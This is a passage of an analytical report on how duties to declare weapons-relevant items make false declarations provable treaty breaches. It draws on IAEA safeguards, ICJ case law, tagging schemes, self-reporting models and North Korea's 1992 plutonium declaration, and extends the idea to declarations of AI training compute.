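# False declarations as provable treaty breaches, from weapons inspections to AI training

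## What a declaration duty adds to a ban

Arms control agreements usually place two kinds of duty on a state. Lawyers call the first kind substantive obligations, which restrict conduct, for example by forbidding a state to build a weapon, hold a chemical or biological agent, or exceed a limit. The second kind are procedural obligations, which include duties to notify, consult, assess and declare. A declaration is a formal statement of what the state holds, has built or has done, and it must be correct, complete and on time. The declaration duty was central to the long disputes over Iraq's weapons declarations and Iran's undeclared nuclear sites, though it looks like paperwork beside the ban it serves. States could apply the same kind of duty to the chips and computations behind advanced artificial intelligence.

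A declaration duty is valuable because an accuser has to prove so much under a ban alone. Bans often depend on purpose, and the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention therefore bans dangerous agents according to what a state intends to do with them. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that this design leaves legitimate research alone and covers new technologies, including pathogens designed with AI. The drawback is that governments struggle to prove intent and to set up any system of verification, and they can disagree over when an agent counts as a weapon.

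Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes are somewhat easier to detect than biological ones. According to teaching material from the EUNPDC, a European Union network of research institutes on non-proliferation, nuclear programmes give off signatures that instruments can pick up at long range, and a militarily significant chemical programme needs large plants and stockpiles that are visible from overhead. Few parts of a biological programme are both specific to weapons work and visible from outside. A finished biological weapon is easy to tell from a vaccine, but the research and production behind them are much harder to tell apart. In Iraq, vaccine plants were among the nominally civilian sites where Iraqis moved equipment and tampered with cameras during a halt in inspections, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*.

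A ban may also depend on a total that nobody can count. If a state may hold only a certain quantity, an accuser who has seen one warehouse cannot prove a breach without knowing what the others hold. If the state claims to have destroyed everything, he needs to know how much there was to begin with. Some acts also leave little evidence. A nuclear test registers on seismometers on other continents, but a laboratory experiment or a computation leaves only a notebook or a file.

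### From a declaration to a breach

A declaration duty gets round the question of purpose in three steps.

1. A treaty, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council, obliges the state to declare every item of a defined kind. Suppose the kind is "every fermenter larger than 100 litres".
2. Somebody establishes a fact that contradicts the declaration. Inspectors find a 500-litre fermenter in a building that the state left off its list.
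3. The state has broken its duty to declare, whatever the fermenter was for.

The accuser in this example must prove that the tank meets the definition, that the state had it on the date of the declaration, and that the declaration omits it. All three are matters of measurement and record. The accuser need not show that the omission was deliberate, because under the general law of state responsibility, intention matters only where the broken rule makes it relevant. So a clerk's careless mistake can put a state in breach, just as a cover-up can. This makes the breach easy to establish but weaker evidence of anything worse. This report therefore distinguishes a reporting breach, which violates the declaration duty whether or not the omitted item was itself forbidden, from an underlying breach, which violates the ban and which the false declaration may or may not be hiding.

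Even with a declaration duty, someone still has to find a hidden fermenter by getting into the building, photographing it, or hearing about it from a person who worked there. The duty changes the accuser's job once the fermenter is found, and it changes the position of a government with something to hide. Without the duty, the government can keep the tank unmentioned and, if anyone finds it, say that it was for vaccines. With the duty, it can either list the tank and have inspectors come to look at it, or omit it and be in breach from the moment of discovery, even if the tank was for vaccines.

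Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state left out nothing it had to declare. Completeness is much harder to confirm. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting each item on the list, but to confirm that nothing is missing, they would have to search the entire country. They can still prove a declaration incomplete by finding a single item that the state had to declare and didn't.

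Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began by checking whether a state's first report was correct, according to the agency's *Bulletin*. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that inspections should verify completeness as well as correctness, according to a US Department of Energy chronology (2021). The IAEA conceded that it cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state co-operates to a high degree, but a state that has left something out is the least likely to do so.

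### Who receives the declarations

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which the state declares its nuclear material and accepts inspection. Four of these states had not yet concluded one as of May 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Inspectors compare the declarations with facility designs, operating records, surveillance footage and what they see on site. The agency's Board of Governors can report a state to the Security Council, and has done so with Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*.

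The Security Council set up its own inspectorate for Iraq's other weapons. UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission, began work in 1991 after the Gulf War and dealt with biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, replaced it at the end of 1999 and had inspectors in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the invasion of March 2003.

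The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Members declare any chemical weapons and production plants they have, along with certain civilian chemical facilities. OPCW inspectors check the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed.

No comparable body exists for AI, but there are units a state might use in its declarations. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Computing capacity is conveniently measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip from the US company Nvidia. Multiplying capacity by the time the chips spend working gives the FLOP of a run. A limit on training therefore restricts an activity, while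 a declaration of chips describes a stock of equipment. Undeclared training is a run that a state did not declare although an agreement required it to.

### Two kinds of breach in court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, has rejected versions of two arguments that might follow a false declaration. The state that made it might argue that the omission was a formality and that nobody has proved it did anything wrong, while its accuser might argue that the omission proves the forbidden activity. The court ruled in environmental cases, where the procedural duties were to inform a neighbour and to assess a risk rather than to declare weapons, but the legal structure is similar.

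The ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) concerned two mills, known as ENCE and Botnia after the companies behind them, that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay, a treaty, had created a joint commission, CARU. A state planning works that might affect the river had to inform CARU, which had 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If it might, or if CARU could not decide, the planning state had to notify its neighbour, which had 180 days to respond. If the neighbour objected, the two states had another 180 days to negotiate. The treaty also obliged both states to protect the river from pollution.

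Argentina argued that the procedural and substantive duties were indivisible, so that a breach of the procedural ones automatically breached the substantive ones. The ICJ (2010) agreed with Uruguay that each kind should be judged separately. It observed that substantive obligations are often worded broadly, while procedural ones are "narrower and more specific". The two are linked, since informing the neighbour helps to prevent damage, but states answer for them separately. Nothing in the treaty made a breach of one an automatic breach of the other, and keeping the river clean did not excuse a state's failure to inform its neighbour.

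In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ decided the procedural claim largely by comparing dates. CARU asked Uruguay for information about the ENCE mill in October 2002 and again in April 2003. In May 2003 Uruguay sent a summary written for the public, which CARU found inadequate, and CARU asked twice more. Uruguay gave the mill its initial environmental authorisation anyway on 9 October 2003, and sent Argentina the impact assessment only afterwards, on 27 October and 7 November. For the Botnia mill, it sent CARU nothing before the authorisation of 14 February 2005. Uruguay objected that the companies had told CARU about their plans in good time. The Court answered that the duty was the state's and that information from companies could not replace the state's own. By the same logic, a government could hardly excuse an undeclared site by saying that inspectors had already heard about it from someone else.

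Pollution was harder to prove. Argentina brought evidence of rising levels of industrial chemicals in the sediment, a fish with elevated dioxins, clams that had lost fat, and microscopic animals without their spines. Uruguay replied that other industries lined the river, that the fish migrate, and that the mill had never used one of the chemicals. The ICJ found no conclusive evidence that the Botnia mill had harmed the river since it started up in November 2007, or that Uruguay had failed to take due care. The judges voted thirteen to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, and eleven to three that it had kept its substantive ones.

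Argentina asked the ICJ to order the mill dismantled, and the Court refused. It reasoned that the treaty did not forbid Uruguay to build once the negotiation period had ended, and that demolition would be disproportionate because Uruguay had breached no substantive obligation. The lack of a substantive breach also meant that Argentina got no compensation for its claimed losses in tourism and farming. The Court did not require Uruguay to guarantee that it would behave differently in future, because courts presume that states act in good faith. Argentina received only the Court's public declaration of the breach, which counts in law as a form of reparation called "satisfaction".

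Five years later the Court took the same approach in a dispute over a road. Costa Rica had begun in December 2010 to build Route 1856, which follows Nicaragua's San Juan River for 108 kilometres. This time the procedural duty came from general international law and needed no special treaty. The Court explained in the ICJ's *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road* judgment that a state whose project risks significant cross-border harm must assess the environmental impact before work starts. The judges inferred the risk from the road's plan, which put about half of the riverside stretch within 100 metres of the bank and some of it within 5 metres, often on slopes, with protected wetlands nearby.

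Costa Rica said that an emergency had exempted it from assessing the road's environmental impact. But it issued the emergency decree in February 2011, after the works had begun, and the project was going to take years. It also pointed to several environmental studies, the main one from November 2013. The ICJ held that an assessment has to come before the project, so these studies, which described the effects of a road that was already there, did not meet the duty. The court unanimously found a breach, according to its press release on the judgment, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015).

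Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had harmed the river. Its expert estimated that the road sent 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment into the river each year, while Costa Rica estimated about 75,000. Even on Nicaragua's figures, the road added at most 2 per cent to the river's total load of roughly 13 million tonnes, which varies a great deal naturally. The only measurements before the ICJ, which a Nicaraguan institute had taken in 2011 and 2012, showed no significant effect. The ICJ therefore gave Nicaragua, too, only a declaration of the breach. It declined to order Costa Rica to restore the land or pay compensation, because these are remedies for material injury and Nicaragua had proved none. In the companion case, decided in the same judgment, it held that Nicaragua owed compensation for the material damage it had caused by digging channels on Costa Rican territory.

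*The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, by the French legal scholars Maljean-Dubois and Richard, criticizes the reasoning of *Pulp Mills* on this point. It calls the line between procedural and substantive obligations artificial and blames it for leaving Argentina with satisfaction as its only remedy. The criticism has some force, and more in weapons cases than in river cases. Everyone could see the mill and the road, and both sides could sample the water. A state that hides a laboratory may also hide the evidence of what it was for, and if the penalty depends on proof of the underlying breach, successful concealment also lowers the penalty. A mild version of this problem arose in the road case. Costa Rica would have had a duty to notify Nicaragua if a proper assessment had confirmed the risk, but it never made one, so the Court did not rule on whether it should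 have notified.

Still, a reporting breach is provable because the duty to report is separate from the duty not to pollute. If Argentina had won its argument that the duties were indivisible, Uruguay could have tried to use the same argument to claim that the clean river excused its silence. The drawback is that a reporting breach, though easy to prove, carries only a light consequence by default. A government that wants a false declaration to lead to more than an adverse finding needs either a clause in the agreement that penalizes the omission itself or a political body, such as the Security Council, that is willing to act on it.

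## Writing the duty so that one undeclared item is a breach

Negotiators who want a single undeclared item to prove a breach can borrow from a Cold War proposal for counting missiles. The 1987 INF Treaty banned a class of US and Soviet missiles. A total ban is relatively easy to police, because a single sighting of a banned missile proves a violation. A limit of 1,000 missiles, for example, is harder to police, because any missile an inspector sees may be one of the permitted thousand.

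Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, suggested a way to police a limit as if it were a ban. The parties make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons, and fix one to each weapon. Tags must be impossible to copy, or to move to another weapon without leaving a trace. A limit of 1,000 missiles then becomes a ban on untagged missiles. One sighting of an untagged missile is prima facie evidence of a violation, so it establishes the breach unless the state can rebut it.

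The physicist Richard Garwin (2001), in *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, compared tags to number plates. To count cars without plates, officials would have to gather them all in a few fields and make sure that no car remained anywhere else. With plates, they can check any car they happen to meet. A declaration works in the same way if every permitted item has a serial number that is hard to fake and the state has listed all the numbers. An item missing from the list is then equivalent to a missile without a tag.

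### The arithmetic of a single sighting

Fetter and Garwin imagined a state that hides 100 untagged missiles in the area where it deploys its legal ones. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of spotting any given missile there. An inspection finds 100 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 illegal missiles on average, so four inspections a year would find an average of 1.6 after two years. If the missiles are scattered independently, the chance of finding none in that time is about e^(−1.6), or 20 per cent, so the inspectors have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one. The number of legal missiles does not affect this result.

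Without tags, the inspectors could only count missiles. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the state has 1,100. Over the same eight inspections, they would expect to see 16 missiles if the state were complying and 17.6 if it were cheating. Chance typically moves the count up or down by about 4 (the standard deviation, here the square root of 16), so a count of 18 would not prove a breach. The expected excess would reach two standard deviations only after about 200 inspections, which would take fifty years at four a year. Even then, the inspectors would need to know their detection rate precisely. If it were 22 per cent rather than 20, a state with exactly 1,000 missiles would also produce an average of 17.6 sightings over eight inspections.

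The 80 per cent figure assumes that the missiles are scattered. If the state parked all 100 in one spot, the inspectors would have to choose that spot, and eight inspections of 1 per cent each would give them only about an 8 per cent chance of doing so. Tagging would not raise that chance, although it would make a sighting conclusive.

Tags also help more when they are harder to fake. *Tags*, by Fetter and Garwin, works through a case from the talks on conventional forces in Europe, then under way. A state is allowed 20,000 tanks, spread over 50 sites, and secretly adds 10 per cent more. If the tags are only painted numbers, the state can paint duplicates on the extra tanks, and inspectors catch it only when they find the same number twice. Visiting two random sites a week and checking a tenth of the tanks at each, they would need about a year to have a 50 per cent chance of finding a duplicate.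 If each tag is physically unique, such as a pattern of glitter set in epoxy, checking 40 tanks at a single site gives them a 98 per cent chance of detecting the violation on the first visit.

With a declared list, inspectors can check for a large excess by sampling a small number of items. Richard Garwin's *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990) gives the example of a battalion that has declared 200 tanks. If the tanks had no tags, inspectors would have no evidence of a violation until they had found 201. With numbered tags and a declared list, they can search at random and compare the first 23 tanks they find with the list. If a tenth of the battalion's tanks were missing from the list, the chance that all 23 would be on it is 0.9²³, or about 9 per cent. Twenty-three matches therefore give roughly 90 per cent confidence that the battalion is not hiding an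 excess that large among its declared tanks.

### What tags and lists cannot do

None of this helps with weapons in places that inspectors never visit. Richard Garwin pointed out that a state could put 100 nuclear warheads in a mine, an ordinary armoury or the basement of a guarded government building. Because these warheads would never have entered the system, checking the tags on the others would not reveal them.

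Tags can still make a hidden stock harder to maintain and hide. Fetter and Garwin reasoned that if inspectors watch the declared factories, test ranges and repair depots, a cheating state cannot send untagged missiles there and has to build a second, secret set of facilities. Every untagged missile also needs special handling, so more people learn of the violation, and a train crash can expose it. They added that a hidden stock generally has to be a sizeable fraction of the legal one before it matters militarily, which makes it harder to keep secret. Their reasoning applies better to missiles, which need maintenance and crews, than to a small quantity of a biological agent in a freezer.

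The same paper describes a drawback of conclusive evidence: it gives a guilty state more reason to prevent anyone from obtaining it. A state with an untagged missile in a shed will keep inspectors out by citing a safety problem or a holiday, and accept criticism for the delay. Meanwhile, other governments may have become so used to treating an untagged missile as proof that they accept nothing less.

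Drafters can deal with this by making obstruction itself a breach. The Security Council did so for Iraq in 2002, when paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441 coupled false statements and omissions with failure to co-operate. Fetter and Garwin described a narrower version, in which sensors at a factory gate detect any object large enough to be a missile limited by the treaty. The state can declare the object or let inspectors look inside and see that it is something else. If it does neither, it is in violation once the object leaves the factory. The burden of proof for undeclared objects is on the state, so inspectors don't have to prove that the object was a missile.

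Tags also cannot make up for a vague definition. Fetter and Garwin considered a limit on soldiers in which every soldier in a zone would carry an identity card with a thumbprint. If an inspector met a man in uniform with an automatic weapon and no card, the government could say he was a policeman or a customs officer. Unless the treaty defined "soldier" clearly enough to settle whether he was one, the inspector could not prove a breach.

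### Choosing what to declare

Drafters do better to define a declarable item by its physical features than by its purpose, as a 100-litre rule for fermenters does. The same applies to cruise missiles, because the nuclear and conventional versions look almost identical and a state could swap the warheads in a crisis. If the duty covered only nuclear cruise missiles, inspectors would have to argue over the warhead of each missile they found. If it covers all cruise missiles, a single undeclared one is a breach, whatever warhead it carries.

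A physical definition also makes many innocent things declarable. Breweries and vaccine makers have to fill in forms, and companies worry about their trade secrets. Richard Garwin raised this worry in 1990 about inspections of arms plants, where unrelated commercial work might be going on in the same building. A physical definition therefore works best for objects with few civilian uses, such as tanks rather than lorries.

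When the object has many parts, the drafters must also decide which part counts. Fetter and Garwin warned against tagging a tank's fender, since a crew could unbolt it and move it from tank to tank to get each one past the inspectors. They preferred the turret, which is valuable and hard to remove or conceal, so a limit on turrets is in effect a limit on tanks. A duty to declare fermenters could likewise apply to the vessel rather than its pumps, which a laboratory can replace quickly.

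The threshold is the size above which an item must be declared. A low threshold leaves less room for evasion, but it covers more items and so brings more paperwork and more honest mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, noted that when each report costs something to process, it may not be worth requiring reports of the least harmful acts. A threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it. If the threshold is 100 litres, a laboratory could install six 90-litre fermenters and have 540 litres of capacity without declaring anything. The usual remedy is to count the total capacity at each site, but a state might then spread its equipment across several sites. Thresholds for clusters of AI chips would have the same problem.

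The threshold should therefore be well below the amount that would matter, so that a state would need many small sites to gain anything, but it need not be zero. Drafters can estimate how many sub-threshold items a dangerous programme would require and whether anyone could run that many unnoticed. A weapons programme that needed 5,000 litres, for example, would require 56 of those 90-litre fermenters, with the staff and supplies to run them.

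### Dates and updates

A state can easily arrange for its declaration to be true on one day of the year. Richard Garwin recalled that during the Vietnam War, limits on US forces in South-East Asia sometimes applied at the end of each month, and personnel commonly flew out of the theatre to keep the count within the limit. A state could do the same with tanks or fermenters if its duty applied only on a set date. A continuing duty, under which the state updates its list whenever it acquires or moves an item, prevents this but takes more work to administer.

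The list must also close before the inspectors choose where to go. Fetter and Garwin worried that a state would keep a reserve of unused tags and stick them on whichever weapons were about to be inspected. The equivalent for a written list is an entry added on the morning of the visit. If the rules allow a month to report new equipment, a government caught with an unlisted fermenter will say that it arrived last week. Inspectors then have to prove when it arrived, perhaps from a delivery note that the government holds.

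States may refuse to hand over a complete and current list because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Richard Garwin proposed that each unit send an encrypted table every day, with a line for each item. The inspected side would unlock a line only when inspectors asked about that item. Few officials liked the idea of giving an adversary even an encrypted list of nuclear warheads, so in 2001 Garwin proposed handing over only a short code computed from each line. Nobody can work out the line from its code or write a different line that gives the same code, so the state can't change its declaration later. When inspectors find a warhead, the state shows them the line for it, and they compute the code again. The warhead was on the list if the code matches one they already hold, and it wasn't if the state can't produce a matching line.

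Drafters can require a state to declare what it builds or does either before the work begins or after it ends. Prior declaration is more useful to an accuser. If the state had to declare a plant before pouring the concrete, a photograph of an undeclared plant's foundations shows a breach. If it only had to declare finished plants, the government can say that it was going to report the plant later. The IAEA made its deadline for declaring new nuclear facilities earlier for this reason, in a rule known as Modified Code 3.1. The drawback is that a state that must declare early will file many corrections as its plans change.

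### Honest mistakes

Drafters can keep the default rule of strict liability, under which even a careless omission is a breach, or they can require that the declarer knew the statement was false, as US criminal law does for lies to federal officials. Requiring knowledge is fair to a person who may go to prison, but in a treaty it would bring back the problem of proving intent.

Strict liability, however, can also put a state in breach when it has no extra missiles. Suppose a state keeps exactly to its limit of 1,000 missiles but has lost the tags on 20 of them because of bad glue or bad weather. Over two years, the same eight inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one untagged missile. If the state had lost 100 tags, the chance would be 80 per cent, the same as for the state hiding 100 extra missiles. One sighting would prove a reporting breach in either case, but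 inspectors could not tell from it which of the two states they were dealing with.

False alarms also help cheats. Fetter and Garwin feared that a state might deliberately cause a series of them before moving its illegal weapons, so that a real sighting would look like another glue failure. A treaty body that announces a breach for every misspelt serial number creates similar cover, because people stop paying attention to its announcements.

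So drafters have reason to set a threshold below which an error isn't a breach. Domestic law has a similar threshold, since a false statement must be "material" to be a crime. Griffin (2009), in *Criminal Lying, Prosecutorial Power, and Social Meaning*, wanted courts to take that rule more seriously. A court assessing the effect of a lie might consider what conduct was under investigation, whether the questioner induced the lie, and whether the lie harmed or could have harmed the investigation. For a treaty, the last test would be whether an error could have kept inspectors away from something they were entitled to see. Leaving a building out of a declaration could do that, but giving the wrong room number for a fermenter in a declared building probably couldn't.

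States can abuse a floor that is set as an amount of permitted error. A rule that forgave errors of up to 1 per cent would let a state with 1,000 missiles leave ten undeclared. It is safer to forgive certain kinds of error, such as mistakes in describing a listed item, and never to forgive the omission of an item above the threshold. The treaty can then treat every such omission as a breach and reserve heavy penalties for omissions that are repeated, large or deliberately concealed. A breach can be found without proving intent, which the parties consider only when they decide how to respond.

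Strict liability also gives a government a reason to keep good inventories, because it is answerable for its clerks' mistakes. Richard Garwin observed that a state should want such records of its warheads anyway, so that it would notice if one went missing.

### What it should cost to own up

Some states will find that they left an item out of their declarations, and others will decide to disclose one they hid, perhaps after a change of government. The treaty needs to specify what happens when they come forward. States won't confess if they face the full penalty for it, but if there is no penalty for confessing before discovery, a state can hide an item for years and declare it only when inspectors are about to find it.

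Kaplow and Shavell, of Harvard Law School, used a mathematical model of law enforcement to work out what sanction people should face if they confess. In the model, a person can gain a benefit *b* by committing a harmful act. The authority examines people at random with probability *p*, and anyone it catches receives a sanction *s*. A person who considers only the average outcome will commit the act if *b* is at least *ps*, the expected sanction. If people can also report themselves and receive a smaller, certain sanction *r*, someone who has committed the act will report it if *r* is no greater than *ps*. The authority should therefore set *r* equal to *ps* or slightly below it.

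Suppose the sanction is 100 and the chance of getting caught is 20 per cent. The expected sanction for hiding the act is then 20, so the authority charges 19 for a confession. This hardly changes deterrence, because a person who would gain 10 from the act still refrains and one who would gain 30 still goes ahead, but the second person now confesses. If the authority charged 50, nobody would confess. A charge of 5 would lead everyone to confess, but people who stood to gain between 5 and 20 would now find the act worthwhile.

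When people report their own violations, the authority has fewer inspections to make. If it examines 20 per cent of 1,000 people, it makes 200 inspections. If 300 of them have committed the act and say so, it needs to examine only 20 per cent of the other 700, which is 140. Those who confess also exchange an uncertain penalty for a fixed one, which most people prefer.

Under the model, the discount for correcting a declaration within the permitted window should shrink as the evidence against the state grows. A state that comes forward when its chance of exposure is 20 per cent should face about 20 per cent of the full penalty. If inspectors have photographed the building and asked to visit, and the chance has risen to 80 per cent, it should face about 80 per cent. A treaty can approximate this by setting a small penalty for corrections in the first months and a larger one later, and by allowing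 no correction for an item once inspectors have asked about it.

Kaplow and Shavell pointed out that if examiners sometimes make mistakes, but the scheme otherwise works perfectly and every guilty person confesses, then everyone the authority later punishes for a false report is innocent. We shouldn't expect every guilty state to confess, but the result is still a reason not to make the penalty for an omission enormous on the grounds that it should never be needed.

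They also explained why real people often keep quiet. The discount may be too small, or the person may underestimate the risk. A firm may not know that a chemical it uses is on the regulated list. Some people know from their circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. All four reasons apply to governments, and the last applies most to those with the best-hidden programmes.

A more important difference is that a government that declares a secret weapon usually has to give it up, while the wrongdoer in the model keeps the benefit he has already had. Let the weapon be worth *V* to the government. The expected loss from hiding it is then 20 per cent of the sanction and of the weapon's value, or 20 + 0.2*V*, and the loss from confessing is *r* + *V*. Confessing is better only if *r* is below 20 − 0.8*V*. If the weapon is worth more than 25, a quarter of the full sanction, the government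 would not confess even if *r* were zero.

A correction window is therefore likely to get states to declare careless omissions and abandoned projects, but rarely an active programme. South Korea's 2004 disclosure of past nuclear experiments was of the first kind. The window is still worth having because once innocent omissions have been corrected, inspectors can be more suspicious of those that remain, and a state that didn't use the window will find it harder to blame a clerical error.

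### The Capone objection

Prosecutors have long charged people they suspect of serious crimes with lesser ones that are easier to prove. In 1931 the US government convicted the Chicago gangster Al Capone of failing to pay income tax because it could not readily prove the bootlegging, bribery and murder. Prosecutors often use false-statement charges in the same way. After an investigation into possible insider trading by the businesswoman Martha Stewart, they convicted her of lying to investigators instead. Critics usually object that this practice is unfair to the defendant, and its defenders reply that he did commit the lesser crime.

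Richman and Stuntz (2005), in *Al Capone's Revenge*, largely accepted that answer but objected that substitute charges harm everyone else. The public learns from a criminal charge what happened and whether the authorities are doing their job, and other criminals learn what they will be punished for. A substitute charge makes both harder to learn. The lesson of the Capone case for a gangster was to stay out of the newspapers and at least pretend to pay his taxes. Richman and Stuntz saw the same problem in terrorism cases after 2001. The US Justice Department charged suspects with offences such as immigration violations, then wanted credit for stopping terrorists without having shown in court that the suspects were terrorists.

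A government that imposes a penalty for an undeclared fermenter and announces that it has stopped a biological weapon is in the same position as the Justice Department. It has proved only that the fermenter was undeclared, so other states may reasonably doubt that there was a weapon, and may doubt the next accusation too. A state that does want a weapon may conclude that it should prepare its declarations more carefully.

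Richman and Stuntz conceded that in terrorism cases there may be no realistic alternative to substitute charges. In *When Pretexts Make Sense* (Dorf on Law, 2009), the legal scholar Sherry Colb disliked the prosecution of the baseball player Miguel Tejada for lying to congressional staff about steroids, because it was doubtful whether steroid use deserved prosecution at all. But she thought that letting an offender go free could be worse than using a substitute charge when the underlying offence is grave and the authorities cannot prosecute it directly. She listed the harms of substitute charges as hypocrisy, selective enforcement, and the risk that the suspicion is wrong.

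Weapons of mass destruction plainly meet her test of gravity. The objection is also weaker against a well-drafted declaration duty than against a tax charge, because an undeclared fermenter could be used to make biological weapons, while Capone's tax returns had nothing to do with his murders. A closer domestic parallel is the US law on toxic spills, which Kaplow and Shavell cited. A company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances can be punished for that failure, separately from any penalty for the spill, and it is clear from the charge what the company failed to report. The parallel holds only if the list is limited to items closely connected to the danger. If negotiators add equipment that no weapons programme needs, they will make it easy to bring cases like Capone's, and governments will be tempted to bring them against unpopular states.

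## Showing that a declaration is false

Even under a well-drafted treaty, inspectors have to establish the fact that contradicts the declaration. They usually begin by comparing the declaration with other evidence, such as their own measurements, suppliers' sales records, satellite images and interviews with people who worked in the programme. For nuclear material, the IAEA's methods also include environmental sampling and remote monitoring, according to FDD's *Perspectives on the DPRK* (2019), a briefing from a Washington think tank. If the inspectors find a discrepancy, they ask the state to explain it. They test the explanation, perhaps by taking another sample or visiting another building, and report to the body that decides whether the state is in breach.

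The safeguards agreement that North Korea signed in 1992 gives these steps a legal form. The text is in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them with independent measurements. If the state's information, including its explanations, is inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places that routine inspections don't. If the Board of Governors decides that an action such as granting access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay, even while a dispute is pending. The Board can report the state to the Security Council if the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, even without finding that any has.

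Inspectors ask for explanations because most discrepancies are innocent. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that states make many mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up (IAEA, 1993). A false explanation is also useful, since it gives inspectors another statement to check.

### Undeclared items and balance gaps

The strongest evidence against a declaration is an undeclared item, such as a fermenter that isn't on the state's list. Inspectors can photograph and seal it, and because it is either present or absent, the state can't blame a rounding error. If the item is an unlabelled drum, though, inspectors may need laboratory work to match it to the treaty's definition.

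A balance gap is weaker evidence. It is the difference between the amount a state should have, by the records, and the amount it can account for. Nuclear inspectors call it material unaccounted for, and calculate it for each plant, or part of a plant, over a set period:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships out 780 kg and has 64 kg at the end. It should have 70 kg left, so 6 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, or it may be stuck inside the pipes or have gone out with the waste. The gap may also come from measurement error, because all four figures are measurements and none is exact.

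Suppose the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kg. In an honest plant that loses nothing, the gap will vary around zero, and in some years it will be negative, an apparent gain of plutonium. Inspectors must choose how large a gap sets off an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, the threshold is 1.645 × 3, or about 4.9 kg. The 6 kg gap is above this threshold, but an honest plant would have a gap at least that large in about 2 per cent of years.

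The same threshold determines how much a state can remove without much risk of detection. If it takes 4.9 kg, the threshold amount, measurement error is as likely to put the gap below the threshold as above it, so inspectors have an even chance of noticing. They have a 95 per cent chance only when the loss is twice the threshold, or about 9.9 kg. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and inspectors would miss a loss of that size about 15 per cent of the time.

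Raising the threshold to 7 kg would cut false alarms to 1 per cent, but inspectors would then catch an 8 kg loss only 63 per cent of the time. More precise measurement improves both figures. If the error were 1 kg, a threshold of 1.6 kg would keep false alarms at 5 per cent, and inspectors would catch a loss of 3.3 kg 95 per cent of the time.

A state can also remove the material slowly. If it takes 2 kg a year for four years, it has only a 16 per cent chance of setting off the alarm in any one year. If the errors in different years are independent, it has about a 49 per cent chance of taking all 8 kg without an alarm. Inspectors can add up the gaps over several years to look for a steady loss, but the measurement errors accumulate too.

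An alarm is weaker proof than the 95 per cent suggests. Suppose inspectors check 100 plants, and one of them has lost 9.9 kg. They should expect about five false alarms from the 99 plants with no loss and one real alarm from the other. An accuser who treated every alarm as proof of theft would be wrong about five times in six. A balance gap is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it is rarely enough to prove a breach by itself. UN inspectors had this problem with the bacterial growth media that Iraq imported and couldn't account for, and inspectors counting AI chips could have it too.

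Traces of material are evidence that falls between a found object and a calculated gap. A trace, such as the uranium particles inspectors found in Iran, can show that undeclared material was once present without showing how much there was or where it went. The evidence against North Korea in 1992 was similar.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months. The agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an extract from a history that the IAEA published. On 4 May 1992, North Korea sent the IAEA its Initial Report, the declaration of its nuclear material.

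Before the report, the IAEA had officially known only about a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly in North Korea. The report listed a 5-megawatt reactor that North Korea had built itself, two much larger ones under construction, a fuel plant, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory" at Yongbyon. The laboratory was really a reprocessing plant, where chemists dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate the plutonium from the waste.

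North Korea showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had separated, from damaged fuel rods reprocessed in a single campaign in 1990. When Blix visited in May 1992, his hosts told him their only earlier experience was a 1975–77 experiment that produced a few grams. He asked whether they had run a pilot plant in between, and they said they had gone straight from the experiment to building the laboratory.

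The claim of a single campaign was specific enough for chemists to test. Plutonium has several isotopes, or forms with different atomic weights, and their proportions depend partly on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. The isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since helps chemists estimate when the plutonium was last purified. If one batch of fuel was processed once, its plutonium and waste should match each other and the reactor's records.

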